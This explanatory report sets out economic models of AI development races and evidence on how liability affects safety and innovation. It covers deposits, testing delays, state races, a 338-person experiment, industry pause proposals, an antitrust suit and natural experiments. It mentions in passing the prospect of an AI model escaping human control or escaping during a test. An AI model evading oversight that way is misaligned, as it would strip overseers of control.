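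Under Tan's equations, the deposit would have to be twice the harm to each firm, or $800 billion here, to make the firms as careful as a planner who counted both their losses. Tan accepts that no company or state could post enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller deposit still helps because it raises the value AGI must have before a firm gains from launching it. The planner counts only the two firms' losses, so including harm to everyone else would make the ideal deposit even larger.

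A deposit also works only if every firm has to post it. If only one of the two firms must, the other launches and both face the same catastrophe. Liability can therefore slow this kind of race, but only if the rule applies to every firm and takes effect before launch, and somebody issues the certificates it relies on.

A firm has even more reason to race when it thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose one of the firms believes its competitor's launch would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and its own would carry 30%. Coming second now costs it an expected $160 billion, and the advantage of launching first grows from $50 billion to $90 billion. Tan calls the extra $40 billion a saviour premium. This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who worry most about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry.

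All this depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the last row of the table, the race in the example ends if the second firm gets 36% of the prize. This could happen because a rule makes winners share or because the lead is worth less than people think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, better information about the prize might achieve some of what a binding rule would.

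Trout expects competition to increase investment in preventing many types of accident, so rules binding every firm are most useful against rare catastrophes.

### When firms release too early or too late

In a less extreme model by Choi and colleagues, the first firm gets a larger market share instead of the whole prize. Two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it for one period first. Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs $5 billion in damages, and there is a 20% chance that the product is unsafe. If both firms sell it, they split the profit or the damages. For simplicity, suppose also that testing always reveals a fault and that both products have the same faults.

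Each firm expects to earn $400 million if both wait and $300 million if both release at once. The outcome depends on how much of the market an early firm would keep after its rival arrived.

| Share an early firm keeps | Expected profit from releasing alone | Expected profit of the rival that waits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $440 million | $160 million | Both release early |
| 70% | $360 million | $240 million | Both release early or both wait |
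| 60% | $280 million | $320 million | Both wait |

At 80%, each firm gains by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up $100 million worse off than if they had waited. At 70%, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. An assurance that the other firm will wait is therefore enough to stop the rush at 70% but not at 80%.

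Choi and colleagues also worked out how much liability a single firm should face. If users gain as much from the product as the firm earns, the firm receives half the benefit and should pay half the harm. For $10 billion of harm, it should pay $5 billion, the figure used in the example. A firm with no rival would then wait, as society would want, but two competing firms would still release too early if the first to release keeps 80% of the market. Liability above $6.4 billion would make both wait. A court would have to know how much the early firm gains from its lead to set that figure, which would be too high for a firm with no competitor.

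Competition can also cause too much delay. When two products are very similar and testing is poor, a rival's release reveals more than a firm's own tests, so each firm would like the other to go first. A rule that lengthened testing would not help in that case. In the model, however, early release is a useful experiment because a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. Early release would not have that benefit if it caused an irreversible disaster.

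The two groups of economists favour remedies that may conflict. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reduce the leader's advantage. But that would also make entering the market cheaper, and more competitors mean more risk in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Where such measures fall short, Choi and colleagues think direct risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

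### Races between states

A national law cannot bind foreign rivals, and governments may race as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing for a technology that gives a strategic advantage to the first to master it. Each state learns more over time, partly by chance. In every period it can wait, build the most capable version it knows how to make, or build a weaker one it understands better. Building the most capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

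The risk depends partly on how much each state knows. A state that is far behind tends not to cut corners, because it would have little chance of winning even if it did. A hostile state that is only slightly behind may gamble, and the danger then falls if it catches up. But between less hostile states, a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. An export control that holds a rival back could therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on how far behind the rival is and how much it fears losing.

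Enmity, meaning how bad each state thinks it would be for the other to win, never reduces the risk in the model. Stafford and colleagues give the example that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build a new weapon before the United States does, but Russia might.

Easing the trade-off between safety and performance can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two competing states use a version with a 5% risk of disaster because a more powerful one carries a 20% risk. If researchers cut the 20% risk to 10%, the states may switch to the more powerful version, which doubles the risk they face. The research makes everyone safer only if it brings the more powerful version's risk below 5%. Hostile states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so safety research is more likely to help them. An agreement to share safety research may do more good between enemies than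 between friends, unless it also limits what they deploy.

### An experiment with 338 participants

Racers in these models choose by calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race experiment to test how people actually behave. In every round both players chose at the same time and could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

Each round, unsafe development earned a player 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6 points respectively. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied. A setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in the game. Players who always chose unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of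 a setback, depending on their group, and those who chose it half the time had half that chance.

In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 27 points when the maximum risk was 60% and about 7 when it was 90%. But a player who stayed safe against a rival who never did would lose the race and earn about 5 points, the lowest of these scores.

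The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis, one about the level of risk and the other about the players' taste for it. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% risk groups and added the 10% group later. In their main regression, which covered 2,888 decisions the 338 participants made from the second round onwards, neither higher-risk group differed significantly from the 10% group.

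A rival's last move predicted behaviour better. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move (a coefficient of about 0.61). That would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this exploratory finding may not be causal, because each move depends on everything both players have done before. The evidence on position is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to make safer choices, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

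Liability also works by raising a risk-taker's own expected losses, and going from a 60% to a 90% chance of losing everything is a much larger change than most legal reforms would bring. The increase may have had no effect because players at 60% already had a strong reason to avoid mutual risk-taking but lacked confidence in their rival, which would favour common rules.

But the result is weaker evidence about places where developers now expect little liability. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who copy whatever strategy has earned the most. At a maximum risk of 10%, the simulation favoured players who were always unsafe, while at 90% it favoured those who began safely and then copied their rival. A large increase from almost no liability might therefore matter, even if raising liability that is already high does not.

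The participants were ordinary people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa, who played a short game without advice from insurers or lawyers. Each participant and their rival faced the same rules, so the experiment did not test whether a common standard would have made them act more safely.

### Agreements that rivals could enforce

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is hard to reach.

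In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that destroys both businesses continues until both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, even without a law or penalty, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. With a long enough delay, both may continue until disaster strikes. Both also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, whereas they very likely stop if trust is high. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped when it would otherwise have stopped at the same time.

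This suggests that one of the most useful things a common authority could do is confirm what each firm is doing. Inspectors who could quickly check that a competitor had halted a training run might achieve more than a larger fine after an accident. However, stopping is easier to trust in the model than in practice, because a firm in the model can never restart, while real companies can resume training.

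*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties, but only for firms that break a promise. In its model of the race, unsafe development can be 1.5 times as fast as safe development, but it may end in a setback that wipes out the unsafe firm's gains. If the chance of a setback is above 33%, the firms as a group do better when all of them develop safely. But firms that copy the most successful approach become safe only when the chance is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, firms need some outside pressure to develop safely.

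Punishing all unsafe development would provide that push, but it would also suppress risk-taking below 33%, where the group gains from moving fast. A regulator often cannot tell which case applies. Han and colleagues therefore let each firm promise to develop safely if its rival promises the same. If a firm breaks its promise, either the rival or an outside institution slows it down. A firm that never promised faces no penalty, but its rival is then free to cut corners too. In their simulations, this produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone and left firms free to take worthwhile risks.

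The 33% threshold includes only the firms' own gains and losses. When the victims are outsiders, a much smaller risk may be too high, and two firms could both refuse to commit to anything while the public bears the harm. Voluntary commitments therefore work best where the danger falls mainly on the developers, which is often not the case with frontier AI.

### The companies' proposals in autumn 2026

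On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Amodei had proposed, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. It later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

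On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific plan, in which developers would agree on a level of capability and not exceed it until they could monitor their models better. He wanted to define the level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). But he did not specify what improvement in monitoring would be enough or who would check it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a published score could help rivals see when one of them had stopped, provided they could trust the score.

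Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal on 30 November, calling for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause in arguing that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind. At about the same time, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. A law would bind developers that refused to join an agreement, including any hoping to overtake firms that had slowed down.

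Critics suspect that the companies want to protect their own position. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the September proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei's essay had openly included the aim of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. President Trump called the underlying fear, that AI would take over the world, a hoax.

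Rules that firms support out of self-interest can still improve safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues in the University of Chicago article that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on its form. Costly testing and paperwork burden small firms most. A limit on capability restrains the leader first and gives others time to catch up, unless it applies so early that newcomers cannot build a competitive product. A rule that lets existing leaders decide who has adequate safeguards deserves the most suspicion.

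### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. They cite the public replies of 12 September and the July statement by employees as evidence.

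The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani reports that they argue an agreement between companies is a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could escape human control and thinks private deals between profit-seeking companies would make this more likely.

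If the race models are right, a company that slows down alone may lose its position, so competition makes the first of these lawful routes the hardest. The second depends on a government willing to act. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

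The lawsuit does not establish that the companies broke the law. A court would have to decide whether four executives who publicly endorsed the same idea had made an agreement. The threat of a suit also did not stop OpenAI from proposing common limits two months later. The threat may matter more once a proposal becomes specific, because a vague statement of support carries less legal risk than a contract that sets a limit, requires companies to share data on progress and penalises any that break it. Han and colleagues' model relies on such a contract. Competition law would also apply to mergers that reduced the number of companies in the race. A government could remove much of the legal risk by setting the limit itself or by clearly authorising the companies to agree on one.

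## The case that liability and regulation cost more than they protect

A court or a government can also set the wrong standard. Sceptics expect this to happen so often that the public would be better off with fewer rules. Dean Ball, a technology policy researcher, argues this from the history of software. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that a "liability wall" protected American software from most lawsuits as the industry grew. Tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, mostly deals with physical injury and damage, which software rarely causes directly. Lawyers have also struggled to define careful programming. And users accept terms of service that disclaim all the developer's liability. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but they still enforce them for software.

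No statute protects software in general from liability, so judges could remove that protection without any new law. Apple has paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over software that managed iPhone batteries, and Snap faced liability over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Ball expects AI to bring more such cases. He would keep the protection for ordinary software but is not sure AI should have it. He worries that juries will define developers' duties one lawsuit at a time, and that companies unable to predict the outcome will hold back useful products along with dangerous ones.

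Ball thinks expanding liability has failed before. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how American judges extended strict liability to manufactured goods in the mid-20th century, hoping for a "race to the top" on safety. By the early 1980s, doctors' malpractice premiums were rising 30% a year, towns removed diving boards from swimming pools, and many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. But Ball accepts that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so his history covers the costs without the benefits. It is also hard to tell how much of software's growth was due to the lack of lawsuits, because software is cheap to copy and needs no factories, which could have helped it grow anyway.

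Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is just as doubtful about a central regulator. He points out that many proposed rules applied only to models above a certain threshold and would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable. He adds that agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress often underfunds them. The bureau that enforces chip export controls has support from both parties, but it is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems. A regulator in that condition could delay releases without finding the faults that would justify the delay.

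LawAI, a legal research institute, replies to sceptics that liability may be preferable if officials cannot judge AI risks, because it does not require anyone to agree on the risk in advance. But AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that relying heavily on lawsuits may also be premature, because society has not yet settled what it expects of AI.

Other sceptics add that companies will spend money on lawyers and insurance instead of safety, that engineers will stop writing down risks, that large firms will cope with the rules more easily than small ones, and that work will move abroad.

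### What delay costs

Every week of testing keeps a product from people who would benefit from it. In the testing-time example, delay costs the developer $5 million a week. If it costs users another $5 million a week, the best testing time is 3.7 weeks. A developer that must pay for all the harm tests for 6.4 weeks because it ignores the users' loss from delay, and society ends up about $8 million worse off. In this case, making the developer pay for only half the harm would lead it to test for 3.7 weeks.

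Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Courts still have to estimate those benefits, which is difficult because the people harmed by delay seldom appear in court. A jury can see a patient injured by a diagnostic tool, but a patient who would have benefited from an unreleased tool may never know it existed. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* warns that over-regulating AI may preserve flawed human decisions that AI could have improved.

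Courts may also treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

This argument is strongest when the people who face the risk also get the benefit, as when a patient agrees to try an uncertain treatment. It is weaker when the risk falls on someone who never agreed to it, such as a hospital whose computers are attacked with somebody else's AI model. A reader objected to Ball on Hyperdimensional that a contract between a developer and its customer cannot settle what either owes a stranger. Ball replied that harm to complete bystanders is probably rare, and he accepted that contracts do not deal with catastrophes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how common and severe harm to bystanders will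 be.

### Liability and research spending

The best-known test of whether liability suppresses innovation supports the sceptics only when liability costs are very high. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure each firm's legal risk. Liability costs raised research intensity, which is research spending relative to a firm's size, by 15% at the sample average, but lowered it when they were very high. The increase was larger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if firms were redesigning their goods to avoid lawsuits.

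The study compared firms at roughly the same time, so it cannot show that liability caused the extra research. Innovative firms may simply attract more lawsuits. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales. On his sceptical reading of the results, heavy liability discourages new products and unpredictable awards make the problem worse. By 2008 American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, the largest for $145 billion. A firm that cannot predict an award cannot tell which safety spending would reduce it. The punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses could be just as hard to predict.

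If Ball is right that software developers have faced little liability so far, AI companies may be at the low end of Viscusi and Moore's range. A moderate increase in liability would then be more likely to encourage research than to suppress it.

### The implant makers that lost their suppliers

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, an American jaw implant maker, went bankrupt after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants of any kind. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were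 unwilling to serve the implant industry, mainly because they feared being sued.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had prompted lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with patenting for other devices. By their preferred estimate, applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk implants fell by about half.

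Most of this innovation seems to have been lost rather than moved to other devices or countries. Companies switching to other devices could explain at most 17% of the fall in patenting. Implant patenting by non-American applicants did not change significantly in European patent records, so foreign inventors did not make up the difference. The most valuable patents, measured by citations from later patents, declined along with the least valuable. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, although this figure does not fully allow for the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

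In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials from liability if they did not help design, test or make the implants. Patenting recovered within about five years but did not rise above its earlier trend, which suggests that some of the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model could be in DuPont's position. If hospitals brought in 1% of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it might refuse to sell to them. But DuPont's material was not at fault, whereas a model's own behaviour can cause harm, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it. The implant case is therefore a good argument for protecting suppliers that cannot make the final product safer, but a weaker one for protecting frontier developers. Dropping one group of customers also would not remove the risk of a model escaping during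 a test.

### New products during a lawsuit

Lawsuits against a product's makers have had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Its rivals in that category slowed down about half as much. Other categories showed no decline, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

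Research did not slow down during the lawsuits, and a larger share of the firms' patents concerned safety. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reported injuries and deaths, both in total and as a share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors using the newer devices less. On this evidence, lawsuits delayed new products and moved research towards safety. But seven years is a long delay for AI, because developers replace their models much sooner than that.

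Publicity can also redirect research. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. The courts cleared the scanner makers because the hospitals had set up the machines wrongly. But Galasso and Luo report in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that after heavy press coverage, patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled relative to other scanner technology. Manufacturers revived a technique they had shelved because it was slow, which cut doses by up to 90% in some uses. Sceptics of liability can cite this as a safety improvement made without it. However, publicity worked here because the hospitals buying the scanners cared about the risk once they knew of it, and an AI company's customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers.

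### Legal cover and missing records

A firm can reduce its expected damages without making anything safer. After the jaw implant lawsuits, many of the suppliers that stayed in the market required customers to cover any legal claims and prove they had enough insurance to do so. Another reader of Ball's essays noted that oil tanker companies often put each ship in a separate company, so that a victim has nobody worth suing. An AI developer could deliberately make itself judgment-proof in the same way, by putting a risky product in a separate company.

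R Street, a free-market think tank, reports that the cost of the American tort system grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, nearly twice as fast as the economy. That alone does not show that the system costs too much, because the harm it prevents may also have grown. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues more specifically that people who already insure themselves against injury would pay for cover again through higher prices if strict liability made companies insure against the same injuries. This extra cost could exceed the gain in safety.

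Liability may also discourage companies from writing down what they know. In a lawsuit, each side can use discovery to demand the other's internal documents. An engineer who writes that a model could help attackers creates evidence for a future plaintiff, so the company's lawyers may prefer the engineer to raise the concern in conversation. The warning might then never reach the executive who sets the release date.

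Device makers face a similar problem. If they redesign a product during a lawsuit, the other side may present the change as proof that the original was defective, so lawyers advise caution. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this was a real concern, and it may help explain why companies delay new products until the lawsuits end.

Firms also appear to gain by keeping faults out of public view. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report problems in bulk, and it did not publish the 5.8 million reports it received this way. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made lawsuits more likely but unpublished ones did not. But industry insiders said that firms used the system mainly to save time, and firms did not use it more when they had more serious injuries to report. So these firms had an incentive to hide faults but do not seem to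 have acted on it much.

A legislature can weaken that incentive by protecting honest reports. American law generally bars plaintiffs in civil lawsuits from using as evidence the reports that medical device makers must file with the FDA. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's incident reports and risk assessments. But victims already struggle to prove carelessness, and the protected documents may be their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect the report but still let victims obtain the test results behind it.

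### Large firms and foreign rivals

AEI argues that laws like Colorado's, which regulates AI used in decisions about people, will concentrate the industry in a few large companies because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, and 10% at one with sales of $100 million. The implant study offers some support for this argument. Patenting fell by 18% to 38% in firms of every size, but least among the six largest. Galasso and Luo suggest that these firms could afford to insure their remaining suppliers or find new ones abroad.

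A law can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers. Ball warns that a threshold based on a model's size or computing power will come to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, so he would regulate the leading companies directly. Having fewer competitors could also improve safety. The largest CT scanner manufacturers were the quickest to introduce low-dose machines, and in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, risk rises with the number of firms. Concentration may still leave customers worse off overall because of higher prices and less choice.

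Foreign implant makers that sold in the United States faced the same product liability law as American ones, so moving abroad does not by itself free a company from American liability. But foreign suppliers without significant American assets or sales were harder to sue, and were more willing to keep supplying foreign implant makers. By the same logic, the AI developers hardest to sue would be foreign ones that publish free open-weight models and own nothing in the country where the harm occurs.

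### Safe harbours

Ball proposes a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered, and a certified developer could not be sued in tort when customers misused its model. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the private body would audit each developer every year and could withdraw the protection. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. The government could revoke the licence of a negligent certifier.

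A safe harbour could also speed up the use of AI. In a 2025 interview that Ball quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that nobody can deploy these systems today unless a human takes on the liability. If he is right, legal uncertainty is already delaying companies, and clearer rules would help them.

Medical devices show that an official standard can reduce this uncertainty. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not use state liability law to challenge features of a device that the FDA had reviewed under its strictest approval process. Lawsuits over those devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing faults instead of design. But these devices received protection only after passing a full scientific review before sale,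 a much harder test than a yearly audit of a developer's practices.

Companies can already tell a jury that they followed industry standards, and the jury may decide that the standards were too low. One reply to Ball's essay objects that an automatic safe harbour would remove that check, and that companies left to set their own standards would choose easy ones. Public licensing of the certifiers partly answers this objection. But certifiers that compete for developers' business may still be lenient, and a person harmed by a user with no money would get no compensation.

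Haykel (2025), in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, considers combining immunity for audited developers with a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. The United States set up such a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had threatened the supply, and finances it with a tax on each dose. Such a fund pays victims faster than a court would, but a flat tax costs a careful company as much as a careless one. To reward safety, an AI fund would have to charge riskier developers more.

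### What would change a sceptic's mind

Researchers could test the sceptical case. If liability rises and developers keep selling to hospitals and other risky customers at similar prices, while serious incidents per use fall, the comparison with DuPont fails. If outside auditors find that engineers file as many candid risk reports after a major lawsuit as before it, the fear of legal discovery matters less than sceptics think. Researchers could also use company accounts to check whether the extra money went to testing or to lawyers and insurers.

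Researchers could use the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as an early test of the sceptics' case. They could compare each model's release dates and rates of harm in Europe and the United States, and record which features developers leave out of the European version. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if models arrived later in Europe and caused just as much harm there. Later releases alone would not prove them right, because the extra time might have made the models safer.

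## What happened to accidents when liability rose or fell

Lawsuits can drive suppliers away and delay new products. Economists have studied whether they also prevent accidents by using natural experiments, in which a new law or court ruling changes liability for some people while similar people remain under the old rules. Researchers then compare how conduct or harm changed in the two groups. Without a comparison group, they could easily credit the law with an improvement that came from better technology or a slower economy.

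Five studies of how liability affects harm cover oil drilling, industrial pollution, car insurance, small aircraft and military hospitals. More liability meant less harm in drilling, pollution and driving. It meant more accidents in small aircraft, and made no measurable difference to patients' health in military hospitals.

### Companies that could leave the bill to others

A small oil company in Texas could once cause more damage than the company was worth and avoid paying for it by going bankrupt. A 2001 law made this harder by requiring drillers to buy a bond, a form of insurance that covers environmental costs a company cannot pay itself. Insurers set the bond's price based on each driller's ability to pay and safety record, according to *Risky business* (2019), a research summary from the American Economic Association.

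The state had assigned each driller a month for renewing its annual licence, and drillers needed a bond from their first renewal in or after March 2002. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares drillers that already needed a bond with similar ones whose renewal was still months away.

The smallest companies reacted most. Among the smallest fifth of drillers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in both years. Output at the smaller 80% of companies fell by about 5% once they needed a bond, and Boomhower found no comparable drop when companies renewed their licences in other years.

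Environmental harm fell too. Small companies that closed left about nine abandoned wells for every 100 leases they had operated before the rule, and about three afterwards. Violations of state rules per lease fell by about 23%, and the American Economic Association reports that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not large ones. Some small drillers improved their practices, while the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. Larger companies took over much of the production.

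These environmental results are less certain than the result for output, because they compare the years before and after the rule, and other things in Texas may also have changed in that time. But an improvement unrelated to the rule would probably have reduced violations at large companies too.

Even with the rule, by 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 inactive wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells were especially likely to pass to low-value companies. Wells that changed hands kept producing similar amounts, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

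A large company can avoid some costs by leaving them with a subsidiary, without going bankrupt itself. In 1998 the US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to hold parent companies liable for the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable more readily than others, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country.

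Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that in the regions where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to subsidiaries elsewhere. The plants did less to reduce pollution but did not produce more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the fall in abatement during production at 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel report in their slides that the increase in emissions came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as one would expect if parents were relying on subsidiaries that could not pay. The study measured emissions, not illness, so it does not show how many people the extra pollution hurt.

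### Drivers and pilots

Under no-fault car insurance, injured people claim from their own insurer, and the law limits lawsuits against the driver who caused the crash. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) compared all 50 American states and the District of Columbia over time from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws or made insurance compulsory. They estimated that reducing drivers' liability through no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

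The size of this effect is uncertain. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same study, puts it at about 10%. In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, the two estimates would mean 60 and 100 extra deaths. The summary suggests that drivers may go faster, drink more before driving, wear seat belts less or simply drive further, but a count of deaths cannot show which of these happened. Wider insurance coverage also increased deaths, and supporters of compulsory insurance for AI developers have to address this moral hazard.

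For small aircraft, less liability led to fewer accidents. Planes last for decades, and American manufacturers could be sued over any they had ever built. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their liability for planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. A typical manufacturer faced up to 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and about 80 by 2001.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, pointed out that the law could not have changed the design of these planes, which were already at least 18 years old. Any change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots, who could no longer sue the manufacturer after a crash. The study used a sample of 20,000 aircraft covering 1982 to 2003 to compare planes whose manufacturers could no longer be sued with planes whose manufacturers still could, controlling for age, model and year.

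The chance that a plane would have an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from roughly 74 to 66 per 10,000 aircraft. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the published estimate as 13.6%. A second comparison, using only planes that turned 18 after the law passed, produced almost the same estimate as the first. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, which makes it less likely that the effect came from some other change that happens when a plane turns 18.

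Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew 67% fewer hours at night, although night hours had made up only about 13% of flying. To measure precautions, the researchers looked at crashes that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that these would involve careful and careless pilots alike. Among the planes in these crashes, the law increased the proportion inspected in the past year by 14.5%.

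The estimate of lives saved is weaker. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the law would have prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year at 1993 accident levels. That death figure assumes that fatal crashes fell in line with the rest, but when they separated serious accidents from minor ones, only minor ones had fallen. According to Tabarrok's summary, the published version also found fewer major accidents not involving mechanical failure, a kind that pilots can do more to prevent.

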